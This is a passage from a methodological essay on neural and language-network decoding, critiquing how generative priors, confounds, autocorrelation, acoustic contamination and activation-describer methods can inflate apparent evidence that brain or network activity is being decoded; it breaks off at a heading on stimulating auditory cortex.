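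These figures are evidence against simple memorising, but they don't rule out a large contribution from the pretrained parts, which had probably been trained on most of these words. It is also surprising that an adaptor trained on less than 20 minutes of speech could produce so many new words. It may do this by predicting pieces of words, which new words share with familiar ones.

Neither reviewer asked about repeated sentences. The researchers report 599 sentences in their results but 499 in their methods. If patients heard 499 different sentences, some more than once, a random split by trial could put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. The 100 extra presentations would make up about a sixth of the test trials. Such repeats probably don't explain the result, because nearly half the words in the perfectly decoded sentences were not in the training set, and a sentence repeated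 from that set would contain no new words.

The decoder's mistakes give more direct evidence of a prior. The sounds s and z differ only in voicing, and people confuse them, but a reviewer noticed that the decoder did not seem to. Li and colleagues attribute this to the speech generator, Parler-TTS, which they suggest favours the word that fits the context when the decoded signal is ambiguous between "sip" and "zip". They did not test this, and the adaptor or Whisper could have the same effect. In any case, the confusions in the output are not a reliable guide to which sounds the patient's brain confuses.

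The other reviewer asked how much the acoustic pathway contributes to the result and suggested running the voice-cloning system on each pathway separately. Li and colleagues declined because the system needs both a text and a voice. They could still have partly answered the question by combining the decoded text with an unrelated speaker's voice. In their first response, they also promised results without adjusting the voice-cloning system to the experiment's collection of sentences. In their later reply, they argued that the adjustment had not used any test sentences.

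Both reviewers were satisfied with the revised study, and the journal rated its evidence as solid. Li and colleagues describe their aim as mainly engineering, and a strong prior helps a speech device. But they also conclude that brain activity aligns with the linguistic features of language networks. The word error rate is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because they did not measure how much of the decoder's success comes from its language components.

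### Training a decoder on noise

Researchers can measure the prior's contribution by training a second decoder on noise from the start. This decoder can learn which words and sentences are common, but nothing about the brain. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, ran this test on systems that try to recover text from scalp recordings (EEG) of people reading sentences. The systems pass the recordings through an encoder into a pretrained language network, which generates the text.

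Earlier researchers had tested such systems with teacher forcing, in which the language network receives the correct previous words at each step instead of the ones it has produced. It can then often guess the next word from the sentence so far, and a wrong guess doesn't affect later ones because it is replaced with the correct word.

Jo and colleagues trained and tested the decoder on every combination of EEG and random noise. The table gives results for the language network BART on one set of reading tasks. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the true sentence.

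| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Noise worked as well as EEG in every case. Without teacher forcing, the decoder often began its sentences with "He was", whatever the participant had read. When the participant had read a remark about a mediocre film, the decoder produced a sentence about someone being elected to the US House of Representatives. Another language network, T5, scored slightly higher without teacher forcing when trained and tested on EEG (16.6) than on noise (15.5).

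*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several prominent systems still rely on teacher forcing, and that without it they produce no output that researchers can meaningfully assess.

These results come from scalp recordings, which the skull blurs, so they don't imply that intracranial decoders make no use of neural signals. But the same control would suit the linguistic pathway that Li and colleagues built. It would require retraining the pathway's adaptor on noise and comparing the resulting word error rate with the original one.

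### Restricting how much brain data gets through

A noise baseline shows what a decoder can do with no brain data. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends this by varying how much information from the brain recording the decoder can use. It compresses each recording into a short list of $L$ numbers, using a linear map trained with the rest of the decoder, and measures how reconstruction quality changes as $L$ grows. It also estimates a floor, by training and running the decoder on random numbers, and where possible a ceiling, by giving the generator the features it would receive if the brain decoding were perfect.

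They tested the method on fMRI data rather than intracranial recordings. One of the systems they studied, Brain-Diffuser, reconstructs photographs that people have seen. It predicts an image's features from about 14,000 voxels in the visual areas, and a pretrained image generator turns those features into a picture. Compressing the voxels to 50 numbers preserved 75 to 100 percent of the original performance, depending on the measure. About 16 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in those 50 numbers, so the numbers were partly redundant.

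Scores for random input were surprisingly high. On one measure of similarity in content, random input scored 0.48, and perfect decoding would have scored 0.88. A system that scored 0.6 would therefore be less than a third of the way from the score with no brain data to the best score its generator allows.

Mayo and colleagues also tested a decoder that reconstructs language, including stories that people heard. The language model GPT proposes the next words, and the decoder keeps those whose predicted brain response best fits the recording. The proposals act as the prior and the fit as the likelihood. With random numbers in place of brain data, the decoder scored about 0.79 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and has a maximum of 1.

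When the researchers compressed the brain data to a single number, the decoder still produced fluent English. For a passage about two people who had moved to Florida and had both been to college, it produced a story about someone being sick in a bathroom. With the full recording, it produced text about a university and a move to another state, which is closer to the topic but gets most of the details wrong.

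A decoder with a small bottleneck may still use a lot of information, because each number can take many values. Fifty 32-bit numbers could in principle carry 1,600 bits, though noise in the recordings makes the real amount much smaller. The method also works poorly when performance is close to the floor, as it was for language, because there is little improvement to divide between small and large bottlenecks.

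### Plausible images from shuffled recordings

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined Brain-Diffuser and a similar system by Takagi and Nishimoto, which Mayo and colleagues also tested. For each image, Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five reconstructions and presented the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across images, which destroyed the relation between brain activity and pictures, and still obtained convincing reconstructions with this procedure. Choosing the best of five gave the decoder information about the right answer, and the generator made every candidate look realistic.

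The choice of pictures also helped both systems. The images in their dataset fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and most test images had close matches in the training set. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a group from training, the decoder often assigned none of that group's test images to the right group, though guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time. A more common measure is how often the decoded features are closer to the correct image than to one other image. On this measure, the decoder often still beat the chance level of 50 percent.

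They trace part of the problem to the mathematics of linear decoding. If a ridge regression predicts a list of features $\hat y$ from brain activity, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the lists in its $N$ training examples:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,y_i.$$

The weights $m_i$ depend on the new brain recording, but the prediction is always a combination of the training examples. If those examples form a few tight clusters, the decoder mostly blends the clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. Their simulations show that more varied training examples reduce the problem.

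The same limit applies to a ridge decoder for spectrograms but does little harm, because a spectrogram with 32 frequency bands has only 32 values at each moment, and several minutes of speech vary enough to cover them. Collapse is a greater risk when researchers predict the hundreds or thousands of features that a pretrained generator requires.

Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the image generators the true features of each picture, to rule out errors in brain decoding. The generated images showed the right subject but often looked quite different from the originals. An older method without a text-guided generator produced images much closer to the originals. It also reconstructed images from a second dataset, whose test pictures belonged to new categories, including simple shapes. The newer systems turned these into realistic but wrong pictures. Reconstructing images from new categories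 is therefore possible from brain activity, but the more realistic reconstructions were less faithful.

### Describing a network's activations in words

Researchers who study neural networks now use language networks as decoders too. The describing network, or describer, receives activations from a target network and describes them or answers questions about them. This is much more flexible than a probe, which can only choose among labels fixed in advance. But a describer also has extensive prior knowledge. If it can infer from the activations what text the target network was processing, it can answer many questions about that text without any other information about the target network.

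*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether describers convey privileged information, meaning information that one can get by inspecting a network's internal states but not by prompting the network and reading its answers. It studies two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language network and prompts it to continue, usually without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a describer to answer questions about the activations for a whole text.

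Their first test used factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language network the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1, a language network with 8 billion weights, LIT and the baseline each answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent. With another network, Ministral, the baseline did better than both methods. These questions therefore cannot show whether a describer has found anything in the activations beyond what the text and its own prior knowledge supply.

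They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language network answer the questions from the reconstructed text. The language network did about as well as LIT on most types of question. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that a language network's final state almost always identifies its input.

For a stricter test, the researchers invented people with a country of origin and favourite foods, drinks, sports, games and music. They trained the target network, but not the describer, on biographies of these people. In one version of the data, each person's name fitted their attributes, so the describer could guess the attributes from stereotypes. In a second version they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up the attributes as well as the people.

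LIT gave the right country for 72 percent of people in the first version, 3 percent in the shuffled version and none in the invented one. In the shuffled version, the describer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target network had learned. So the high score in the first version came largely from the describer's associations with names.

The zero scores on invented attributes are less conclusive. A describer may fail to produce an invented word even if the activations contain the right information. The information may also be hard to find at the layers examined. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, compared with at least about 10 percent for guessing.

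Reversing the experiment, so that the describer had learned about the invented people and the target network had not, gave clearer evidence. A faithful describer should not have been able to recover the people's attributes, but LIT gave the right answer 12 to 45 percent of the time and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but the target network had not learned that list either.

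### Newer describers

Later work has tried to meet these objections. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains describers on a wider range of questions and tests them on tasks that require information missing from the input text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in several ways and published evaluations. They found that the describers became more convenient to use but only marginally more capable, and that invented claims, vague answers and reconstruction of the input text remained problems.

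These describers' answers also come with no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate it. For free-form answers, the best method was to sample 20 answers and measure how often they agreed. But agreement does not show where an answer comes from. In the "sip" and "zip" example, a decoder would give the same answer in about 19 of 20 samples because of its prior.

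*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does not need questions with known answers. One network describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

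However, a description could achieve this by repeating the input text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both networks start by training on summaries of the preceding text, written by the language model Claude, so the describer learns to describe the text before it is rewarded for reconstructing activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that its describer started as a copy of the network it describes, so the two share the same prior knowledge, and the experiments do not separate one network's knowledge from the other's.

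*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports some evidence that descriptions can add information. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was asked to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations apparently contained clues that it did not use when it answered from the text.

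Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger network, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the clues were also in the text, and a good reader would not have needed the activations. The describer may also have learned from its training what kinds of clues to mention. Comparing it with a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write similar descriptions directly from text would help show whether it did.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language network rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but that network could check claims only against the text, so the improvement is in statements a reader could verify without the activations. When the researchers applied this training from the start, the descriptions became vague.

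Descriptions have been less useful for predicting what a network would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a network's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a baseline that used only the transcript.

The best evidence that a describer can draw on more than the text and its own prior comes from networks trained to conceal a word. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions named the network's concealed word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text, but named a word concealed by another network at no more than 2.8 percent. For each base network, the user's message and the describer were the same whichever word was concealed, so neither can explain the difference.

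## Which property the decoder is actually using

A decoder that uses the recording may still be detecting something other than its target. Suppose a decoder learns to tell nouns from verbs in intracranial recordings of people listening to speech. If the nouns in the experiment last longer on average than the verbs, the decoder can succeed by detecting word duration. Duration is then a confound, a property that correlates with the target and could account for the decoder's success.

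Testing on held-out data does not reveal whether a decoder is detecting nouns or word length, because nouns are longer in the test sentences too. Selectivity does not reveal it either. Random labels have no relation to word length, so a decoder that detects length does badly on them and looks selective. The information it uses does come from the recording, unlike the prior knowledge in Li and colleagues' speech generators, but it is about the wrong property. Confounds can come from the stimulus, similarities between neighbouring samples, or the recording itself.

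### Weak correlations in films

*Neuroprobe* (Zahorodnii, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of standard decoding tasks built from recordings of ten epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19, all with depth electrodes. The patients watched 21 different films over 26 sessions, which produced about 43 hours of recordings. In each of the 15 tasks, a decoder receives one second of brain activity, starting when a word begins, and chooses between two answers. Four tasks concern the picture (its brightness, for example), three concern the sound and eight concern the language. For quantities such as pitch, the researchers keep only the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

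Film-makers do not keep these properties independent of one another. Zahorodnii and colleagues measured the correlations between tasks, found an average of 0.12, and called the relations very weak. But many of the decoding scores are low as well, and a weak correlation can explain a low score. Suppose that the target and the confound are both yes-or-no properties, that each applies to half the examples, and that the correlation between them is $\varphi$. If the decoder's output depends only on the confound, which it detects with an AUROC of $A_C$, its AUROC for the target is

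$$A_Z=\tfrac12+\varphi\left(A_C-\tfrac12\right).$$

A decoder that detects a confound with 0.9 accuracy scores 0.548 on the target if the confound's correlation with the target is 0.12, and 0.58 if the correlation is 0.2.

In one of the language tasks, a linear decoder scored 0.58 at predicting whether a word's grammatical head, the word it depends on, comes before or after it. In "the dog barked", the head of "the" is "dog". The first word of a sentence cannot have a head before it, so a decoder could partly succeed by detecting the beginnings of sentences. Zahorodnii and colleagues found that decoding of the head's position peaked 0.625 seconds after the word began, compared with 0.125 seconds for pitch and 0.375 for volume. They describe head position as a high-level feature that the brain processes late. That may be right, but their analysis does not rule out the simpler explanation that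 the decoder is using the word's position in the sentence.

The average correlation also leaves out two tasks, detecting speech and detecting the start of a sentence. Their negative examples contain no speech, so they have no word whose length or part of speech the researchers could correlate with the label. These tasks have the highest scores, at 0.889 and 0.904 for a linear decoder. The decoder could also be using many properties other than speech itself, since speech usually differs from other film sound in loudness and pitch and often comes with a face on the screen.

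Pretraining has not improved decoding much. When Zahorodnii and colleagues trained and tested decoders within a session, a convolutional network with no pretraining averaged 0.669 over the 15 tasks. DIVER-1, which was pretrained on many brain recordings, had the highest average, 0.678, but the difference is about one standard error.

### Decoding a sentence before it begins

Zahorodnii and colleagues also trained linear decoders on 250-millisecond windows at different times around the start of each word. They averaged the results for the 100 electrodes that scored best on each task. For sentence onset, the average AUROC was already 0.55 at 250 milliseconds before the sentence began. They take this as a hint that the brain predicts upcoming speech.

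This is plausible, because listeners do anticipate what others will say. But the decoder was comparing the start of a sentence with intervals that contained no speech, and what came earlier in the film probably differed between the two. The recordings include 38,572 sentences, or one every four seconds on average, and sentences within a conversation are closer together than that. A new sentence therefore often begins just after the previous speaker has stopped, while the moments before an interval without speech are more likely to contain no speech either.

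The decoder may therefore detect the brain's lingering response to the last sentence, or its response to the pause that followed. Truel and colleagues estimate that phonetic information lasts 340 to 500 milliseconds, which makes this a serious possibility. The film also provides cues, such as a cut to the next speaker's face or an audible breath. If the researchers chose the 100 electrodes using the same test scores they averaged, the average will be slightly too high.

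One could compare sentence onsets with moments when speech has paused for just as long but no sentence follows. One could also train a decoder on the film's sound and picture up to the same moment. If that decoder also reached 0.55, the patient's responses to what they had already seen and heard could explain the result. Without such comparisons, the score shows only that brain activity before a sentence differs from brain activity before an interval without speech.

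### Texts from before and after a cutoff date

The same problem arises with probes of language networks when two sets of texts differ in more than the property of interest. Braun discusses a probe by Liu and colleagues that was meant to detect whether a network had seen a text during training. On Wikipedia passages, the probe separated seen from unseen texts with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.655 for the best competing method. But the seen passages described events from before the network's training cutoff, and the unseen ones described later events.

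Das and colleagues found that a classifier could separate such sets well without access to the network, because older and newer texts differ in topic and style. Liu and colleagues also tested their probe on networks that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. In this test, the questions used in training and the unused ones came from the same dataset. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.540 for networks trained on the questions once and 0.519 for those trained on them twice.

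This pattern suggests that the first probe relied largely on the date of the text. It doesn't prove this, because one or two exposures may leave only a faint trace in a network, and a probe might detect heavier exposure without cues from topic or style.

A peak in the middle layers does not show that a probe is detecting memory, because surface differences between texts can also be easier to decode at some layers than at others. Braun measured how well these surface differences could be decoded at each layer and found that, for texts divided by date, the result varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers. Across six comparisons, this variation was larger when the two sets of texts differed more on the surface, with a correlation of 0.87.

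### Neighbouring moments

A decoder that seems to detect loudness may instead be detecting when each second was recorded, because loud scenes in a film and slow changes in an electrode's signal can both last for minutes. Suppose a film is loud for 20 minutes and then quiet for 20, while the signal at one electrode slowly drifts upwards for reasons unrelated to the sound. If a researcher assigns seconds to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test second will have neighbours in the training set. The decoder can then learn which signal levels occurred in the loud part and classify almost every test second correctly.

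The tendency of values at nearby moments to be similar is called temporal autocorrelation. It also makes chance results look significant. If two unrelated series have correlations of $a$ and $b$ with themselves one sample later, then $n$ pairs of samples are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent ones. A two-hour film gives 7,200 one-second samples. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.99, they are worth only about 72. The typical size of an accidental correlation then rises from about 0.01 to 0.12. Shuffling individual seconds to estimate chance would miss this, because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. Shifting one whole series in time preserves it.

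Zahorodnii and colleagues therefore train each decoder on one continuous block of a film and test it on another. For their main results, they go further and train on one film and test on a different one that the same patient watched. To illustrate the problem, they plot the loudness of 18 films and a television episode over time in their supplement and mark the quietest and loudest quarters. The plot shows only loudness, so it does not show how much a random split would raise a decoder's score.

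*BrainBERT* (Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same patients, did split its examples randomly, with 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. Some of its decoders received five seconds of activity around each moment, so two examples one second apart shared four of their five seconds. Much of a test example could therefore also appear in the training data.

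Wang and colleagues' network, pretrained on other sessions and then adjusted for each task, averaged 0.83 over four tasks. A linear decoder given five seconds of activity scored 0.59. Without pretraining, the network scored only 0.60, so overlapping examples do not guarantee a high score. But pretraining might help the network recognise a moment it has partly seen, as well as extract information about sound. Neuroprobe's lower scores cannot show whether this happened, because it uses different inputs, electrodes and versions of the tasks. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have to repeat their analysis with separate blocks.

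Blocks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a slow trend can run through both halves of a film. Testing on another film is stricter, but the recordings may also have drifted between days, which would make the test harder for another reason.

For a language network, an article corresponds to a block of film. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether a scientist or a journalist wrote a text, and splits the data into training and test sets word by word. Each word's activations depend on the words before it, so activations from the same article resemble one another. The probe could identify an article by its topic and output the label it learned for that article. To prevent this, the researcher has to keep all the words of an article, and preferably everything by the same author, in the same set.

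### Sound in the cables

A decoder of heard speech can even succeed without using brain activity, if the recording equipment picks up the sound itself. *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals* (Roussel et al., 2020) examined recordings from five research centres, made while people spoke or listened, and found significant traces of the sound in data from three of them. Further tests, including one that reproduced the effect outside the body, suggest that sound waves shake the cables and connectors, which turn the vibration into electrical noise.

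The high-gamma band is especially vulnerable to contamination because it overlaps with the pitch of many voices. Including high gamma made linear decoding of speech sounds much better in a heavily contaminated recording, but helped very little in one without significant contamination. Roussel and colleagues advise researchers to check for contamination before interpreting high gamma, though they do not conclude that the band lacks real information about speech.

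Their test relies on the fact that a vibration at 110 cycles per second produces electrical noise at 110 cycles per second. Let $A_i(t)$ be the power of the sound at frequency $i$ and $N_j(t)$ the power of the electrode signal at frequency $j$. The test computes every correlation

$$C_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}_t\bigl(A_i(t),N_j(t)\bigr).$$

Contamination produces high values on the table's diagonal, where the two frequencies match. A neural response to a sound can raise power across the high-gamma range, so it need not favour matching frequencies. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* describes a version of the test that averages the diagonal values from 70 to 150 cycles per second and compares the result with 10,000 shuffled versions of the table. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* reports that one channel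 was probably contaminated on three recording days, and that the researchers replaced it with the average of its neighbours.

The test can raise false alarms, because parts of the auditory system follow a low-pitched sound cycle by cycle. According to a summary of research at Mass General, a hospital in Boston, vibration would produce exactly the same signal. The summary suggests attaching vibration sensors and recording from blank pins, which carry no brain signal. It also reports that the strength of the artefact varied between patients, electrodes and sessions, so one clean recording does not mean the next will be clean. Filtering out the artefact afterwards is possible but needs care. *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts* reports that the usual ways of subtracting a reference signal harmed the recordings, while a filter fitted to the artefact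 preserved the neural activity.

Much of the work on acoustic contamination concerns people who are speaking, whose voices vibrate the recording equipment. A loudspeaker can do the same in listening experiments. Contamination would be particularly misleading when the target is a spectrogram, because the decoder could reconstruct it from sound picked up by the equipment instead of from neural activity.

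Timing helps to distinguish contamination from a neural response, because vibration reaches the cables almost at once, while speech cortex responds most strongly after 100 milliseconds or more. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* gives three reasons for ruling out contamination in recordings from patients who watched a film. The relation between sound and brain activity varied between parts of the film, it was significant only at delays of up to 300 milliseconds, and it appeared at frequencies below the 115 cycles per second where Roussel and colleagues had reported the problem. The frequency range is the most convincing reason. Variation between parts of the film proves little, because the sound varies between them too.

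In a neural network, the prompt can put the answer into the activations that a probe reads. Liu and colleagues read activations at the end of a prompt that contained the whole text, followed by a question about whether it was correct. Braun objects to using this method with test questions and their answers. Activations read after the answer reflect how well the network can judge it, and a network usually judges answers better on questions it has seen. The probe could then detect this better performance, which is what researchers wanted to explain by prior exposure. Braun therefore reads the activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears.

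### The same noise heard as two words

Contamination cannot explain a difference between two trials with identical sound. Leonard, Baud and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, created such trials by replacing one speech sound in a word with noise. Most people hear a complete word and do not notice that a sound is missing. When the missing sound is the middle consonant of "faster" or "factor", a listener may hear either word.

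Five patients with dense electrode grids heard these recordings, along with intact versions of both words. For four pairs of words, patients heard the same noisy recording sometimes as one word and sometimes as the other, with each word accounting for at least a quarter of the trials. The researchers could then compare trials in which the sound was the same but the perceived word differed.

One electrode over the superior temporal gyrus responded more strongly to the s in "faster" than to the k in "factor", starting about 100 milliseconds after the consonant. On the noisy trials, it also responded more strongly when the patient heard "faster". Across electrodes, the effect was greatest at about 150 milliseconds.

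Leonard and colleagues then applied a linear spectrogram decoder, which they had trained on separate recordings of natural speech. The reconstruction contained the high-frequency hiss of an s when a patient heard "faster", but not when the patient heard "factor". On average, the reconstruction of a noisy word correlated at 0.58 with the reconstruction of the intact word that the patient reported, and at 0.37 with that of the other word.

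The decoder had learned to reproduce sound, but its output depended partly on what listeners perceived. Its accuracy on ordinary speech could not have shown this, because listeners usually hear such speech correctly. A decoder that reconstructs clear speech well could therefore be using the sound, the percept or both.

Leonard and colleagues could also use activity from before the noise began, including activity in the left frontal cortex, to predict which word a patient would report, with accuracy significantly above chance. In the single-word version of the experiment, patients reported whichever word of the pair they had heard last on about 76 percent of trials. The early activity may therefore contain a trace of the previous word, an expectation, or a random fluctuation that tips perception one way. Leonard and colleagues do not claim to distinguish between these possibilities.

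Some of the difference after the noise could be the same bias continuing, but two findings suggest that the way auditory cortex responds to the noise also changes. The reconstructed hiss came from electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus, while frontal electrodes gave poor reconstructions. A classifier trained on responses to the intact words showed only a non-significant trend when the researchers applied it to activity before the noise. However, the evidence comes from few patients and very few words.

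### Statistical controls and matched stimuli

Few experiments can hold the sound constant, so researchers more often try to remove a confound by calculation. Mesgarani and colleagues did this for pitch and formants. A related measure is the partial correlation between a target $Z$ and a decoder's output $D$, after taking out their linear relation to a confound $C$:

$$r_{ZD\cdot C}=\frac{r_{ZD}-r_{ZC}\,r_{DC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ZC}^2)(1-r_{DC}^2)}}.$$

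Suppose a decoder's output correlates at 0.30 with how surprising each word is. If word length correlates at 0.5 with surprise and at 0.6 with the decoder's output, the numerator of the partial correlation controlling for length is $0.30-0.5\times0.6=0$, so length explains the entire correlation between the output and surprise.

This works only if the researcher measures the confound well. If a fifth of the variance in the length measurements is random error, the two correlations with length shrink to about 0.45 and 0.54, and the partial correlation is 0.08. With thousands of words, that would be highly significant, even though the decoder uses only length. The calculation also misses nonlinear relations, and it can remove too much. An s consists largely of high-frequency energy, so removing that energy also removes most of the evidence for the s.

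Conditional probing asks how much the recorded activity adds to what the confounds already predict. The researcher trains one decoder on a baseline $B$, such as loudness, pitch and word length, and another on the baseline together with the activity $h$. In terms of usable information, the result is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Z\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid B,h).$$

If the baseline leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty about whether a word is a noun or a verb, and adding the brain activity reduces it to 0.87, the activity contributes 0.03 bits. An activity pattern that tracked only word length would contribute nothing. Unlike regression, this method can also capture nonlinear relations if the family of decoders includes them.

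Which property the decoder appears to use depends on what the baseline includes. If the baseline omits a confound, the confound's contribution is attributed to the activity. A network's activations cannot add information to a baseline that contains the whole text, but can only make that information easier to use. In Leonard and colleagues' experiment, even a baseline with the complete sound could not predict which of the two words a patient heard on a given trial, so everything the brain activity revealed about the percept was information the baseline lacked.

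Matching the stimuli in advance avoids much of this calculation. Braun describes several ways to do it when the property is whether a network has seen a text. The best is to divide a single pool of questions at random before training and show the network only half, which requires control over the training. Another is to commission a new set of questions that resembles the old one. GSM1k, a collection of school mathematics problems, matches an existing collection on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the problems. The two sets could still differ in wording, and training a classifier on the text alone can check for this.

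### Replacing parts of the decoder's input

Researchers can also test a trained decoder directly by changing its input. Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, using magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 27 people listening to stories. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Given three seconds of MEG, their decoder picked the right three-second audio clip from 1,005 candidates 39.8 percent of the time.

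To find out whether the decoder used silence, for example, they replaced the MEG from silent moments with the same person's MEG from either other silent moments or moments with sound. Both replacements disrupt the recording, so the difference between them isolates the effect of silence. The table shows how many places lower the right clip ranked among the candidates when the replacement lacked the feature.

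| Feature of the replaced moments | Extra places lost |
|---|---|
| Silence | 75.6 |
| High loudness | 60.8 |
| Vowels | 38.7 |
| Sudden changes in the sound | 36.2 |
| Surprising words | 7.3 |
| Word onsets | 1.0 |
| Rare words | −3.0 |
| Words in random order | −17.8 |

Semenkov and colleagues tested 19 features, and 15 had a significant positive effect. They warn against ranking the features by effect size, because silences last longer than word onsets, so replacing silences changes more of the recording. Still, the decoder clearly uses broad properties of the sound, so a high retrieval score is not by itself evidence that it uses words or meanings.

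The effect of surprising words is harder to interpret. The researchers matched the replacements for person, session and duration, but apparently not for other properties of the speech. Surprising words may also be longer or sound different, although rare words tend to be longer too and had no positive effect. Words in random order had a negative effect, meaning that retrieval improved when MEG from an ordinary story replaced the MEG recorded during these lists. Semenkov and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks coherent speech more closely.

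They had also removed signals from the eyes and heart before training. Eye movements can follow the structure of speech, and heart rate can change with the tension of a story, so either might have helped the decoder without revealing anything about cortex.

### Transfer between speaking, miming and imagining

A decoder that works in a new condition where a confound is absent cannot be using that confound there. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026) applied this idea in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, using depth recordings from one person who spoke 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. They trained a linear spectrogram decoder on each condition and tested each one on all three. They always used the audio of the spoken version as the target, because mouthed and imagined speech have no sound.

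In all nine combinations, the decoded loudness curves correlated with the true ones better than curves from decoders trained on mismatched sentences did. Sound in the cables cannot explain the success on miming or imagining, because there was no sound. It could have contributed to the results for speaking aloud, which were the best.

A correlation between loudness curves is a lenient test, though, because the loudness of different sentences can rise and fall in similar ways. Maghsoudi and colleagues therefore checked whether each reconstruction matched the correct sentence better than it matched the others. On their scale, where zero is chance, the decoder trained and tested on spoken sentences scored 0.32. The decoder trained on miming scored 0.13 on miming but −0.01 on imagined speech. Its output for imagined speech followed the general course of loudness but didn't identify the sentence,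 so the significant correlation for imagined speech is weak evidence that miming and imagining share a code for particular sentences.

The study proposes that imagined speech involves planning, miming adds movement, and speaking aloud adds the sound of one's own voice. The recordings include no listening condition, so they cannot test the claim about sound.

A decoder that also responds to heard speech can be a nuisance in a speech device. *Don't put words in my mouth* describes a decoder that detected spoken syllables very reliably from the sensorimotor cortex, which controls movement of the mouth, but sometimes reported speech when the person was only listening. The researchers had trained it to separate speaking from rest, which did not penalise it for using activity common to speaking and hearing. They also found that a decoder could distinguish speaking from listening with high accuracy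 when the comparison included heard speech.

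## Whether the system uses what can be decoded

A decoder can avoid all of these confounds and still detect a property that the brain or network never uses. Recordings alone cannot show whether a property is used, because it can vary with the activity without affecting what happens next. To test for use, researchers must change the activity and observe what follows.

### Removing a property and replacing it

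A system uses an encoded property if changing its value changes later processing or behaviour in the way the new value predicts. Suppose a language network reads "The keys to the cabinet" and then prefers "are" to "is", and a probe finds that its activations indicate a plural subject. If the network uses that information, editing the activations to indicate a singular subject should make it prefer "is". Let $h$ be the activations, $F$ everything the network computes from them, and $h_{z\to z'}$ the activations after an edit that changes the value $z$ to $z'$. The prediction is

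$$F(h_{z\to z'})\approx F(h'),$$

where $h'$ is the state the network would reach by itself on an input that differs only in that value, such as "The key to the cabinet".

A researcher can also remove the information without replacing it. Removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, while replacement tests whether changing the information is sufficient to change the behaviour.

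| Change to the activations | Expected result if the network uses number | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subject's number | The network no longer reliably chooses the right verb | A second copy elsewhere may hide the loss, or the removal may damage other information |
| Replace plural with singular | The network switches from "are" to "is" | The edit may act through a route that the network does not normally use |

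Replacing information tests a more specific prediction than removing it, because many kinds of damage would make a network worse at choosing verbs, but few would make it consistently choose the verb that matches the edited subject.

### Stimulating auditory cortex

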